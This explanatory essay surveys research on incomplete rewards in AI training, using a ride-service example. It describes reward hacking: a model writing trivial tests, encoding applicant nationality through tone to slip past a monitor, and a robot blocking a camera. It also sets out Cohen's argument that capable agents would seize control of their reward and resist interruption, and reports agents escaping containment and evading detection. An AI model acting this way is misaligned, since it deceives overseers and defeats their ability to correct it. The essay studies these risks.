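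Suppose the training city has a toll road that saves five minutes, and the written reward counts only minutes. If passengers don't mind the toll, this reward produces rides that are five minutes better than those from a reward that avoids tolls. If they dislike the toll as much as ten extra minutes, the rides are worse by the equivalent of five minutes. Let the chance that the designer picks the time-only reward be 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5d)), where d is its advantage in minutes. That chance is 92% if passengers don't mind the toll and 8% if they do. A system that started with even odds between these two cases and then saw the time-only reward would be 92% confident that tolls don't matter.

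If the training city never had ice, a reward that penalized icy roads would have produced the same driving as one that didn't. The designer's choice between them therefore gives no evidence about whether she cares about ice. The system remains as uncertain about this as it was before training, so a cautious planner would avoid an icy shortcut in another town.

This works for ice because the car can detect it and because it was absent from training. It can fail for passengers' fear. Suppose the cars braked late throughout training and frightened their passengers, but nobody told the designer, so she was satisfied with the results and kept the reward. The method would then treat her satisfaction as evidence that late braking is acceptable, and the system would become more confident in the mistake.

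### Leaving the missing attributes alone

After proving that incomplete rewards can cause unlimited loss, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several remedies. They keep the conditions that guarantee the loss and also assume that utility is concave and the constraint is convex. Roughly, this means that each additional unit of an attribute adds no more value than the last and uses no less of the limited resources.

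Their Proposition 2 concerns a robot that can't change any attribute missing from its reward. The designer sets that reward to people's true utility, calculated with the missing attributes at their starting values. Since those attributes stay at their starting values, any increase in the reward is an equal increase in true utility.

In the two-attribute example, suppose the ride service starts at (−2, 1), with very slow rides and calm passengers. Utility is −5.76. If calm has to stay at 1, speed can rise to −1 before the constraint binds, and utility reaches −1.09. Giving up some calm for more speed would raise utility to 0, but the restriction that prevents harmful trades also prevents this one.

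The limit is also hard to impose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the missing attributes are presumably numerous and unknown, so a designer can't list everything the robot must leave alone.

### Revising the reward as priorities change

The other remedies let a person intervene at regular intervals. At each review, she sees how the world has changed and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

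Reviews are useless in the worst case. Between two reviews, the robot might gain a thousandth of a unit of speed while destroying a thousand units of calm, and this would still count as progress on the proxy. More frequent reviews don't help, because the model sets no limit on how fast the robot can do damage. The best guarantee therefore comes from switching the robot off at once, for a gain of zero (Proposition 3).

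Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and add the assumption that the robot is efficient. An efficient robot lowers an attribute missing from the reward only when doing so lets it raise one that the reward includes.

In Theorem 3, the robot is efficient and the designer rewards the J attributes with the highest current sensitivities, meaning those that add the most utility for the room they take up. Close enough to the starting state, any increase in the proxy then increases utility, because the robot moves room from attributes where it adds less utility to attributes where it adds more. The sensitivities change along the way, but for small enough moves the gain is larger than the resulting error, because the gain grows in proportion to the distance traveled and the error grows with its square.

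At (−1, 1), speed has a sensitivity of 2.72 and calm has 0.37, so the company should reward speed. At (0, 0), both sensitivities are 1, and the company should stop. If the service has already gone past that point, calm has the higher sensitivity, so the company should reward calm.

Proposition 4 extends this to a series of reviews. Utility keeps improving as long as the robot can't leave the safe neighborhood between reviews. For example, suppose the service is at (−0.2, 0.2), where utility is −0.04, and the company rewards speed. If speed rises by 0.1 before the next review, utility improves to −0.01. If speed rises by 1 with the same reward, the service ends up at (0.8, −0.8) and utility falls to −0.67.

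The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, which may happen before the robot reaches the best state. To reach that state, Proposition 5 combines the two approaches. At each review, the designer rewards only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. The robot can then make room by reducing the least sensitive attribute.

In the earlier recommendation system example, revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. Revenue and engagement are tied for most sensitive, and diversity and well-being are tied for least. If the designers reward revenue and diversity and hold the other two fixed, the system moves to (5, 1, 5, 7) and utility rises to 18. Engagement is now the most sensitive and well-being the least. Rewarding those two moves the system to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best feasible state.

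### What the reviewer has to know

That last step puts community well-being into the reward, even though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe it as extremely challenging to measure. Their model limits how many attributes a reward can contain, but not which ones. It also lets the reviewer see the whole state of the world, including attributes missing from the reward. The remedies therefore suit a designer who can't specify everything she values at once, but only if she can observe all of it.

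A review requires less information than a reward. To reward calm, the company would have to measure it on the rides it trains on. But it could decide when to stop rewarding speed with only a rough idea of how much passengers would now gain from calmer rides, which a few hundred interviews a month might provide. Reviews could therefore help with some outcomes that are too expensive to measure throughout training.

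Delay is harder to overcome. If a change in the fleet takes three years to affect the buses, each review shows the effects of decisions made three years earlier. To stay within the safe neighborhood, the fleet would have to change very little over three years plus the time between reviews. A company that doubles its fleet every year could not meet that condition.

For the reviews to remain effective, the robot must also not interfere with people's ability to change its proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out.

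### Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty is an attempt to protect things that the designer can't list. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe two versions. Relative reachability penalizes a system for losing easy access to a range of states. Attainable utility preservation penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, often chosen at random:

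R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R is the written reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the system could get on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and "nothing" is the option of not acting. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty.

For example, a robot crossing a room can save two steps, worth 2 points, by knocking over and breaking a lamp in its path. The designer has chosen three other goals at random, and one of them requires an unbroken lamp. Breaking the lamp lowers the attainable return on that goal from 9 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, for an average change of 3. With λ at 1, the penalty is 3, which is more than the 2 points saved, so the robot walks around the lamp. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, so the robot breaks it.

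None of the three goals has to be what the owner wants. The method relies on the owner's real wishes and random goals depending on some of the same things, such as objects staying intact. Both versions reduced side effects in small grid worlds built for safety tests, and attainable utility preservation also worked in larger environments with one additional goal.

Turner and colleagues explain why such a penalty could be the right response to an incomplete reward. In their model, the system doesn't know the true reward until a person reveals it. Until then, the best policy balances the reward the system expects now against its ability to pursue whatever objective it may receive later. They compare the system to an Uber driver who has no customer yet and waits where he can quickly reach many possible ones.

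If the chance of learning the true reward is p at every step, a penalty of similar form solves the problem, with a strength of

λ = p / (1 − p)

In Turner and colleagues' formula, λ is 1 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. λ goes to zero as p approaches zero, so later correction calls for less caution. They write that λ goes to infinity and that later correction therefore calls for more caution, which contradicts their formula. The formula is consistent with another of their results, that a system whose correction lies infinitely far away can do no better than maximize the reward it currently expects.

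On the corrected reading, if no one will ever tell the system that passengers were frightened, p is zero for that part of the reward, and this argument no longer supports any penalty. A designer might still want one as a general precaution, but would need a different justification.

The penalty also has to reflect the harm. Turner and colleagues assume the system observes the complete state. A car that frightens a passenger can still reach the same streets and carry the same number of people afterward, so its attainable returns hardly change. Unless some goal depends on the passenger's calm and the car can detect it, the penalty for frightening her is close to zero. "Doing nothing" may also be a poor baseline for a car at highway speed.

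Preserving the ability to pursue many goals can itself be dangerous. Turner and colleagues warn that a system in a shared environment might prevent people from correcting it to preserve its ability to pursue its current objective.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

The methods so far start with a reward that lacks some terms. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model for a different case, in which the complete reward exists but the system sometimes can't observe it. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem in terms of situations, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the system observes the reward for each step.

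The monitor might be a supervisor, a sensor or a passenger who answers questions on some rides. It either shows the true reward or shows nothing. A hidden reward still counts toward the total the system should maximize. For example, a supervisor who goes home for the evening stops giving scores but still wants the same work done.

A common method of exploration can fail when rewards are hidden. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they start with a high estimate of an untested action's value and lower it after observing a low reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the starting point and a large coin at the far end. The system can observe a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic system starts with the same high estimate for both coins,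 so it takes the nearer one. Because it observes no reward, it never corrects the estimate and takes the small coin again on the next run.

The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but to discover this, the system must first push the button and accept a penalty in exchange for information. Parisi and colleagues propose an alternative that directs the system toward whatever it has tried least often, whether or not it expects a reward there. This leads to the best policy if the system can reach every combination of situation and action, and if every reward is visible under some circumstances.

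Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, also consider cases where some rewards are never visible. They call a problem solvable if the system can observe each reward under at least some circumstances, and unsolvable if even one reward is always hidden. In an unsolvable problem, the system may never be able to learn which policy is best.

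Their goal for such problems is the worst-case policy. Of all the reward functions that fit what the system could ever observe, it assumes the one that gives each permanently hidden reward the lowest allowed value, then finds the best policy for it. If nothing is permanently hidden, this is the best policy overall.

In their illustration, the system can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It can never see what happens on the left. The worst-case policy is to take the gold even if the treasure is there, because nothing the system could observe would reveal the treasure.

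### Learning the worst-case policy

A system that assumes the worst too early will stop looking for rewards it could have seen, while one that stays optimistic for too long will keep returning to rewards that no one can see. Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids both problems by alternating between two kinds of run.

On some runs, the system tries to reveal rewards it has never seen. It estimates an upper limit on the chance that another attempt will succeed. After n failures, that limit is

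1 − e^(−β/n)

where β determines how much evidence the system needs. With β at 3, the limit is 95% after one failure, about 10% after 30 and about 1% after 300, so the system gradually loses interest. On the other runs, it pursues the best policy it can find, with the lowest possible value in place of each reward it has never seen.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes close to the worst-case policy in all but a limited number of steps. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. For example, if passengers answer questions on one ride in 100 instead of one in 10, the limit is ten times higher.

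In tests on 48 small problems, the algorithm did better than the previous leading method on 43 and about matched it on the other five. In one problem, a grid with a treasure worth 1 and a snake worth −10, some squares never showed their rewards. The new algorithm learned to go around those squares, while the older method kept entering them. The hidden rewards were −10, so assuming the worst was correct. If the squares had held treasure, the same caution would have made the system miss it.

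The algorithm counts how often the system has tried each action in each situation, so it is feasible only when there are few enough situations and actions to list. It also requires a known limit on how bad a hidden reward can be.

### When assuming the worst changes nothing

The treasure example has one uncertain action and two known ones. In many settings, the same uncertainty applies to every action. Let m(a) be the measured value of action a, and suppose an unseen loss of anywhere from 0 to c may come on top of it. The worst case for each action is

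m(a) − c

Subtracting the same c from every action's measured value doesn't change how the actions rank. The action with the highest worst-case value is also the one with the highest measured value, so the cautious system chooses the same action it would have chosen if it had ignored the unseen loss.

Take three choices for the ride service, and suppose the company never learns how frightened its passengers were.

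| Choice | Measured value | Worst case if any choice could lose 10 | Worst case if fast rides could lose 10, smooth rides 4 and parking 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Drive smoothly | 7 | −3 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | −10 | 0 |

If every choice could lose the same amount, assuming the worst favors fast driving, just as the measured values do. If the company knows there is a limit to how much smooth driving can frighten a passenger, assuming the worst favors smooth driving instead. But the car's readings can't establish that limit when no ride reveals fear, so the knowledge has to come from another source, perhaps interviews or studies of other drivers.

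The unseen loss could also apply per minute rather than per ride. Assuming the worst would then subtract more reward from longer rides, so the car would drive faster to limit the fear it might be causing. Driving faster might cause more fear.

When any of the three choices could lose 10, any of them could turn out to be the best. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem hopeless if every policy is optimal for some reward function that fits what the system can observe. They also define "unsolvable" more narrowly than Kazemipour and colleagues do, counting a problem with a permanently hidden reward as unsolvable only if no single policy is optimal under every reward function that fits. A problem is therefore still solvable if its hidden reward could never change the best choice.

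### Predicting hidden rewards from visible ones

Predicting hidden rewards from visible ones sometimes works better than assuming the worst. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 point for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 points for spilling water on the floor. It could see these rewards only in the left half of the room. A neural network learned to predict rewards from those in the left half, and the robot used its predictions throughout the room. The robot then watered almost equally well in both halves, although the problem is formally unsolvable.

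It succeeded because plants on the right needed the same care as plants on the left. The researchers then added cacti to the right half and deducted a point each time the robot watered one, but the robot never saw these deductions. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the robot watered them about as often.

To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks tended to agree where they had seen similar examples but could disagree about unfamiliar plants. The most cautious policy repeatedly drew ten of the networks and prepared for the one with the lowest predicted return. In a room with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, the ordinary robot watered one kind about four times per run, though this varied widely between trials. The cautious robot watered that kind about a fifth as often, and it watered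 familiar plants in the hidden half slightly more often than the ordinary robot. The experiment measured how often the robot watered the new plants, so it is evidence of caution but not of better judgment about what those plants needed.

This kind of caution can change a ranking because uncertainty differs between actions. The ride company could use it by interviewing passengers on some rides and training many networks to predict whether passengers were calm on the rest. If the cars began driving on unfamiliar roads, the networks' predictions might differ, and the policy would become more careful. But if the networks' only input is whether each ride was smooth, they would all predict calm even when the car brakes late, and the policy would not become more careful.

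### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

A reward computed from readings can't distinguish situations that produce the same readings. *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* adds that the effect of such a reward depends on what the system can do. For example, a reward for seeing blue objects could teach a system to show itself blue pictures, if it can. The essay concludes that alignment is a property of a reward together with its environment.

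In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, instead attaches the reward to the state of the world. The system doesn't perceive this reward as it acts, but it can estimate the reward at any moment by doing an experiment, which may take a lot of resources.

For this to work, the reward has to depend on something an experiment could detect. Suppose two states have different rewards but lead to the same observations whatever the system does. The system can't learn from experience which state it is in, so if the states call for different actions, it can't learn the best policy. Kosoy therefore treats situations as the same state if no course of action could tell them apart. She also requires the reward to vary continuously, and the reward of a gamble between states to equal the average of their rewards. She proves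 that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average.

An experiment may ruin the thing it measures. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. It controls the tools in the box with levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but doing so makes the tools move wildly and wrecks whatever they have made. The machine has to look often enough to learn which levers make paperclips, then keep the shutter closed so that the paperclips survive.

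Asking a passenger mid-ride whether she is afraid could have the same effect, since the question may alarm her. The company could accept this on a small share of rides to learn how different ways of driving affect passengers, without disturbing the other passengers.

Kosoy's algorithm works similarly. It chooses one plausible account of the environment, follows the best policy for that account for a while, stops to perform the experiment, and updates its beliefs. She proves a bound on how much less reward the algorithm earns than a system that understood the environment from the start. The proof assumes that the experiment takes a limited time on average and that the environment contains no traps, meaning mistakes the system can't undo.

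A town's bus service fails the requirement about traps. Running the cheap rides for three years and counting the remaining bus passengers would reveal the effect. But if the town has closed the depot by then, the company can't restore the service by changing how its cars operate. Kosoy suggests that a system could avoid traps by consulting an outside adviser before it does anything that might be irreversible. This protects it only from traps the adviser knows about, and an adviser who expects people to keep taking the bus would let the cheap rides go ahead.

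## Fourth view: teach the system by something other than reward

All the methods so far let training search for whatever scores well, then try to improve the score or restrain the search. The fourth view holds that some settings need a learning signal that doesn't start such a search. The case for this is strongest when the missing outcome competes with the rewarded ones and nobody will discover the damage in time to repair it. A better proxy requires a measurement, a judge has to know what happened, and even a cautious planner needs some limit on the unseen loss. A company may have none of these but still employ drivers who look after their passengers, and the system could learn from them.

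### Learning from a careful driver

Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of someone doing the task. Suppose that at each moment the company records the situation o, as the car's instruments register it, and the driver's action a. The algorithm adjusts the policy π to make the driver's choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing

Σ log π(a | o), summed over all recorded moments

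No term in this formula represents comfort. But a considerate driver who sees stopped traffic far ahead eases off the accelerator at once, partly because she knows passengers get uneasy when a driver seems not to have noticed. The car learns to slow early because the log contains her early slowing, even though nobody recorded her reason for it.

Suppose the car comes to match her choices in every situation, and she relied only on things the car can also observe. The car then produces the same rides as she does, equally often, and for any outcome h that depends on the driving,

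E_car[h] = E_driver[h]

Here h can be the passenger's calm, a cyclist's annoyance or something nobody has thought of. A proxy needs a stable link to the outcome because the system may learn a new way to produce the same reading. A perfect imitator introduces no new way of driving that could break the link. However, the equation leaves out the effect of who is driving. A passenger can see a human driver look at the traffic ahead, so the same braking may frighten her more when the driver's seat is empty.

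A driver also notices things that the car can't. Suppose half of all passengers are nervous, and the driver brakes early for them and later for everyone else. Early braking keeps 90% of nervous passengers calm and late braking keeps 40% calm, while 95% of the others are calm either way. With this driver, the share of calm rides is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925

A car without a cabin camera can't tell the passengers apart, so it copies the mixture and brakes early on a random half of its rides:

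0.5 × (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40) + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.80

A car that learns by imitation needs the camera's picture only as an input to its policy, whereas a car trained by reward also needs a reward function that uses the picture. With enough recordings of a driver who brakes early for tense passengers, the imitating car can learn to do the same without anyone defining what fear looks like.

### What else the car copies

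The same equation applies to the driver's faults, so if she passes cyclists too closely, the car will too. Copying her also wouldn't save the town's bus route, because that depends on how many cheap rides the company sells, which no driver decided. The recordings also cover only the situations she met. A small steering error can put the car in a position on the road where no careful driver has ever been, so it has no example to copy.

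Imitation also limits how good the system can become. Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained on the Center for AI Policy podcast that predicting how someone would finish an essay may take far more reasoning than the writer used, but the result is still an essay about as good as the writer's. Further training toward another objective might let the system use the extra ability, but it would then no longer be only an imitator.

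Knox grants that long-horizon reward is harder to use than demonstrations and preferences, but argues that with a well-formulated problem it can lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate or identify through preferences. Several of his examples are games, such as Go, chess and poker, where the rules determine who won. These are good evidence of what reward can do when it includes everything that matters, but weaker evidence about a ride service that can measure speed and not calm. Some of that service's improvement over a human driver may come from making the ride less calm for passengers.

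### Why a flat wage teaches nothing

Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to pay a fixed wage doesn't carry over to a system that learns only from reward. A worker without a bonus still has motives, such as pride in the job or the hope of a good reference, but the system has none. If every ride earns 10 points, every policy has an expected return of 10, so the algorithm can't rank one above another, and a car that began by steering at random would keep doing so.

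A fixed reward for time on the road, like an hourly wage, would be worse. Knox notes that adding a constant to every step's reward is sure to leave the best policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but rides vary in length. If the car earns 1 point per minute, a 20-minute route earns 20 points and a 40-minute detour earns 40, so training favors the detour.

A car that first learned from recordings has something closer to a worker's motives, but it can lose them more easily. A contractor can go back to working carefully if the owner withdraws the bonus for speed. But if a reward for progress has trained a car out of braking early, the company has to train it on the recordings again, because removing the reward doesn't restore the habit.

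### Approving a step before its results are known

A designer who wants more than imitation can have an overseer judge what the system does, one step at a time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop a version called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each situation s, training favors the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the expected total of all later rewards. Approval is formally a reward as well, but the system gets no credit for what happens after the step. It can still act with foresight, as long as the overseer supplies it.

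The method is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps combine to earn a high return through an undesired strategy, though no single step would do so alone. For example, a step that looks harmless may weaken a later check on the system. Under MONA, the later reward does not reinforce that step, even if the overseer would never have recognized the trick.

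Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both versions had the same step rewards, so MONA added no reward for coverage. The better result presumably depended on the model's existing tendency to write varied tests.

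In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, the correct decision matched nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and under ordinary training the model learned to convey it through tone. For example, its rewrite called a Welsh teacher's job stable but recommended checking the employment history of an English teacher with the same finances.

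The monitor almost never objected. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

In the third setting, a simulated robot had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it saw a box go in, so a robot that first blocked the camera with a box could score twice. Robots trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but a robot trained one step at a time with accurate approval did not. When the approval was noisy, the robot had to look further ahead to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the robot could complete the task without learning to block the camera.

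### Where approval fails

An overseer who sees nothing wrong with late braking will approve it every time. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, where one bad action looks good by itself. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognizes the expected inputs and returns the expected answers. The system also still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate the current step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. In driving, a step could be a decision to slow down for traffic ahead, since a person can't judge ten steering commands a second.

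Letting the overseer wait for the results, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping assistant, can backfire. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a fixed copy of a model make the decision and checking the outcome. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to it.

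These findings are compatible. Later judgment helped the shoppers because the outcome exposed the assistant's false claim. It did harm in the loan experiment because the summary influenced the decision that produced the later score. For the ride service, an interview after the ride would help expose late braking, but it might reward a car that had also found a way to influence the passenger's answer.

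Requiring approval in advance can also block good actions that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still do better than imitation, since people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

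### The proposal to forbid some agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The main current example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period.

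Cohen and colleagues' concern would remain even if a designer closed every gap in the reward. Reward reaches a system through some physical process, such as a person typing in a score. They argue that if people might withhold the reward, an advanced system that can remove them from the process has a strong incentive to do so.

The fuller argument Cohen gave on the Center for AI Policy podcast rests on several assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, and gathers information when the benefit outweighs what it gives up. It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward would get it more reward, and it can test this without giving up much. Some course of action available to it would also succeed in taking control. Such an agent would set its reward to the maximum, then keep reducing the chance that anyone could interrupt it. The conclusion depends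 on these assumptions, and the argument doesn't cover which agents companies are likely to build.

A valid test has to give the agent a chance to escape human control, which is unsafe if the agent takes it. A test in a fake environment works only until the agent recognizes it as a test, after which the agent has a reason to behave well until its release. Rather than rely on tests, Cohen and colleagues propose banning sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could show that an agent was safe.

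Knox quotes their statement that rigorous technical work would have to come before anyone permitted such agents, and replies that his lecture covers work of that sort. This is a partial answer, because a designer can use his methods to check whether a reward ranks results correctly, but even when it does, a system can still tamper with the readings used to compute the reward.

The proposal doesn't rule out every use of reward. Cohen has also described an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and receives reward only for what happens before the door opens. By the time its actions affect anyone outside, the period in which it can earn reward has ended. The arrangement would be inconvenient for much commercial work, and a driverless car could not operate under it.

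By 2026 the idea had led to further proposals and continued calls for restraint. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and a coauthor of the *Science* article, described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* reports that he has since urged companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, which suggests that the ban is not in force.

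The incidents support the worry that agents can get around restraints. They don't confirm the whole argument, since people detected them and no agent took lasting control. But after them, the advice to rely on monitoring for now looks weaker than it did in January 2025.

### Is imitation itself safe?

Cohen would much prefer developers of advanced systems to rely on imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), he and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that a system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation.

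Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that accurate prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that the part of the program that decides this might seize resources in the outside world to improve its predictions. They reply that this part would only ever have observed its choices affecting the computation it runs in. The simplest explanation is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the world.

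In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, however, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system that only imitates human goals could still surpass people by exchanging information quickly and running many copies of itself at once. Even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could then be dangerous. This weakens the appeal to history, because no human has ever been able to run thousands of copies of himself. Cohen and Hutter's claim is also limited to extinction, and a good imitation of a person can still lie or neglect a cyclist. Current chatbots are a poor test of their claim because companies usually train them first by imitation and then by reward.

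### A predictor with no stake in the result

Bengio's alternative is to train a system to explain what people do without imitating them. The system, which he calls Scientist AI, would form theories about the world and estimate how probable various statements are. People could use it for research or to check the actions that other AI systems propose. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

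The fullest account so far is a safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). It describes a predictor trained on text in which most ordinary sources count only as evidence that someone made a claim. A passenger's review would enter the data as "a passenger wrote that the ride was calm." Whether the ride was calm would be a hidden fact, and the predictor would use all the evidence to estimate the probability that it was.

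Training adjusts the predictor to fit a fixed set of data and never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers. The predictor therefore gets no extra reward if its forecast that the bus route will survive pleases the company. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

Ordinary program code around the predictor decides what to do with an answer. Before allowing an action, it compares the predicted odds of harm with and without it. Suppose the predictor gives the town a 40% chance of losing its bus route if the company cuts fares and 10% if it doesn't. The difference in log-odds is

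ln(0.4 / 0.6) − ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −0.41 + 2.20 = 1.79

If the company had set the limit at 1, the code would have blocked the fare cut. Neither a passenger survey nor a reward for ride quality could have revealed the problem in time.

According to the main theorem, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if the stated assumptions hold. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are rare among the possible starting points for training, and that training does not directly push toward them.

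However, the theorem measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data, not by what actually happens. If nothing in the data links cheap rides to the loss of buses, that reasoner may also expect the route to survive. The predictor can then be honest and satisfy the theorem but still be wrong. Similarly, two rides with the same readings will get the same probability of calm if no other evidence distinguishes them.

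Much of the design is also unfinished. The paper specifies what labeling sources has to achieve but doesn't give a completed algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and the team has proposed experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover larger agents built on top of the predictor. For example, if the ride service used the predicted probability of calm as a reward, its cars could learn to drive in ways that the predictor overrated. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports Bengio as saying that a predictor used as a check must be at least as smart as the systems it checks.

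### Choosing a system by its score

A company can train without reward but still use it to choose which system to release. Suppose it trains 100 cars by imitation, each from a different random start, and keeps the fastest. If their speeds follow a normal distribution, the fastest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If faster cars also tend to be less calming, with a correlation of −0.6, the chosen car will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations less calming than the mean, even though no car was trained with a reward for speed.

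Choosing once has a fairly mild effect. If all 100 cars are close copies of a careful driver, even 1.5 standard deviations may be a small difference. Choosing from 1,000 cars would raise the advantage in speed only from 2.5 standard deviations to about 3.2. The danger grows if the company makes slightly altered copies of each winner and chooses again, because the losses in calm can add up over generations. Evolutionary algorithms work this way, and Knox lists fitness, their measure of success, as another name for return.

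Bengio and colleagues anticipate the problem. Their requirement of consequence invariance also forbids developers from using the results of deploying one predictor to select the next. A developer could still choose the predictor that best fits the fixed data, but could not choose one because its forecasts had brought in the most customers.

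## Does pursuing the measured outcome harm the unmeasured one in practice?

In theory, an outcome missing from the reward may get worse, stay the same or improve, depending on whether it competes with the rewarded ones. Supporters of the four views expect different results. Designers who rely on a proxy, or who keep an incomplete reward and limit how strongly the system pursues it, hope that most missing outcomes won't get much worse. People who prefer to teach the system by other means expect more of those outcomes to get worse.

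Evidence comes from cases where someone rewarded one outcome and later found a way to measure another. Much of it concerns people, because employers paid for measured results long before anyone used them to train machines.

### A factory bonus and secret inspections

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) found clear harm to quality at five manufacturers in Fujian, China. They offered 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks a bonus of about 40% of base pay for higher output. The firms checked quality only lightly and didn't identify who had made a faulty item, so workers risked little by being careless. The researchers secretly hired inspectors who examined every item and noted who had made it.

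Output rose by 16.2% compared with periods when workers had no bonus, and the defect rate rose by 72.4%. Both are relative increases, so the effect on the number of good alarms depends on the initial defect rate. Suppose the workers made 1,000 alarms a day without the bonus, of which 2% were faulty. With the bonus they would make 1,162, of which about 3.4% would be faulty, and the number of good alarms would rise from 980 to 1,122. If the initial defect rate were 20%, the number of good alarms would fall from 800 to 761. The number would stay the same at an initial defect rate of about 16%. Below that rate, a firm could still lose money if a faulty alarm costs it much more than a good one earns.

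Nearly all of the harm came from workers on a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate (a set amount per item), output rose by only 3.7%, and the increase in the defect rate was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the piece-rate workers were already producing close to as much as they could.

This doesn't mean that piece rates protect quality. Those workers may have become less careful when their firms first introduced piece rates, before anyone inspected their work. A small increase in defects would also be hard to detect. If they had traded quality for output at the same rate as the flat-wage workers, a 3.7% rise in output would have come with about a 12% rise in defects.

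A car that has learned considerate driving from recordings is more like the flat-wage workers, because it still has care to lose.

### When the boss can see the unrewarded work

Earlier studies of the same question had mixed results, and most of those that found a trade-off found a small one. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because the employer in most of the earlier studies could see quality, even though it didn't pay for it. The workers knew this and expected to keep working for the same employer.

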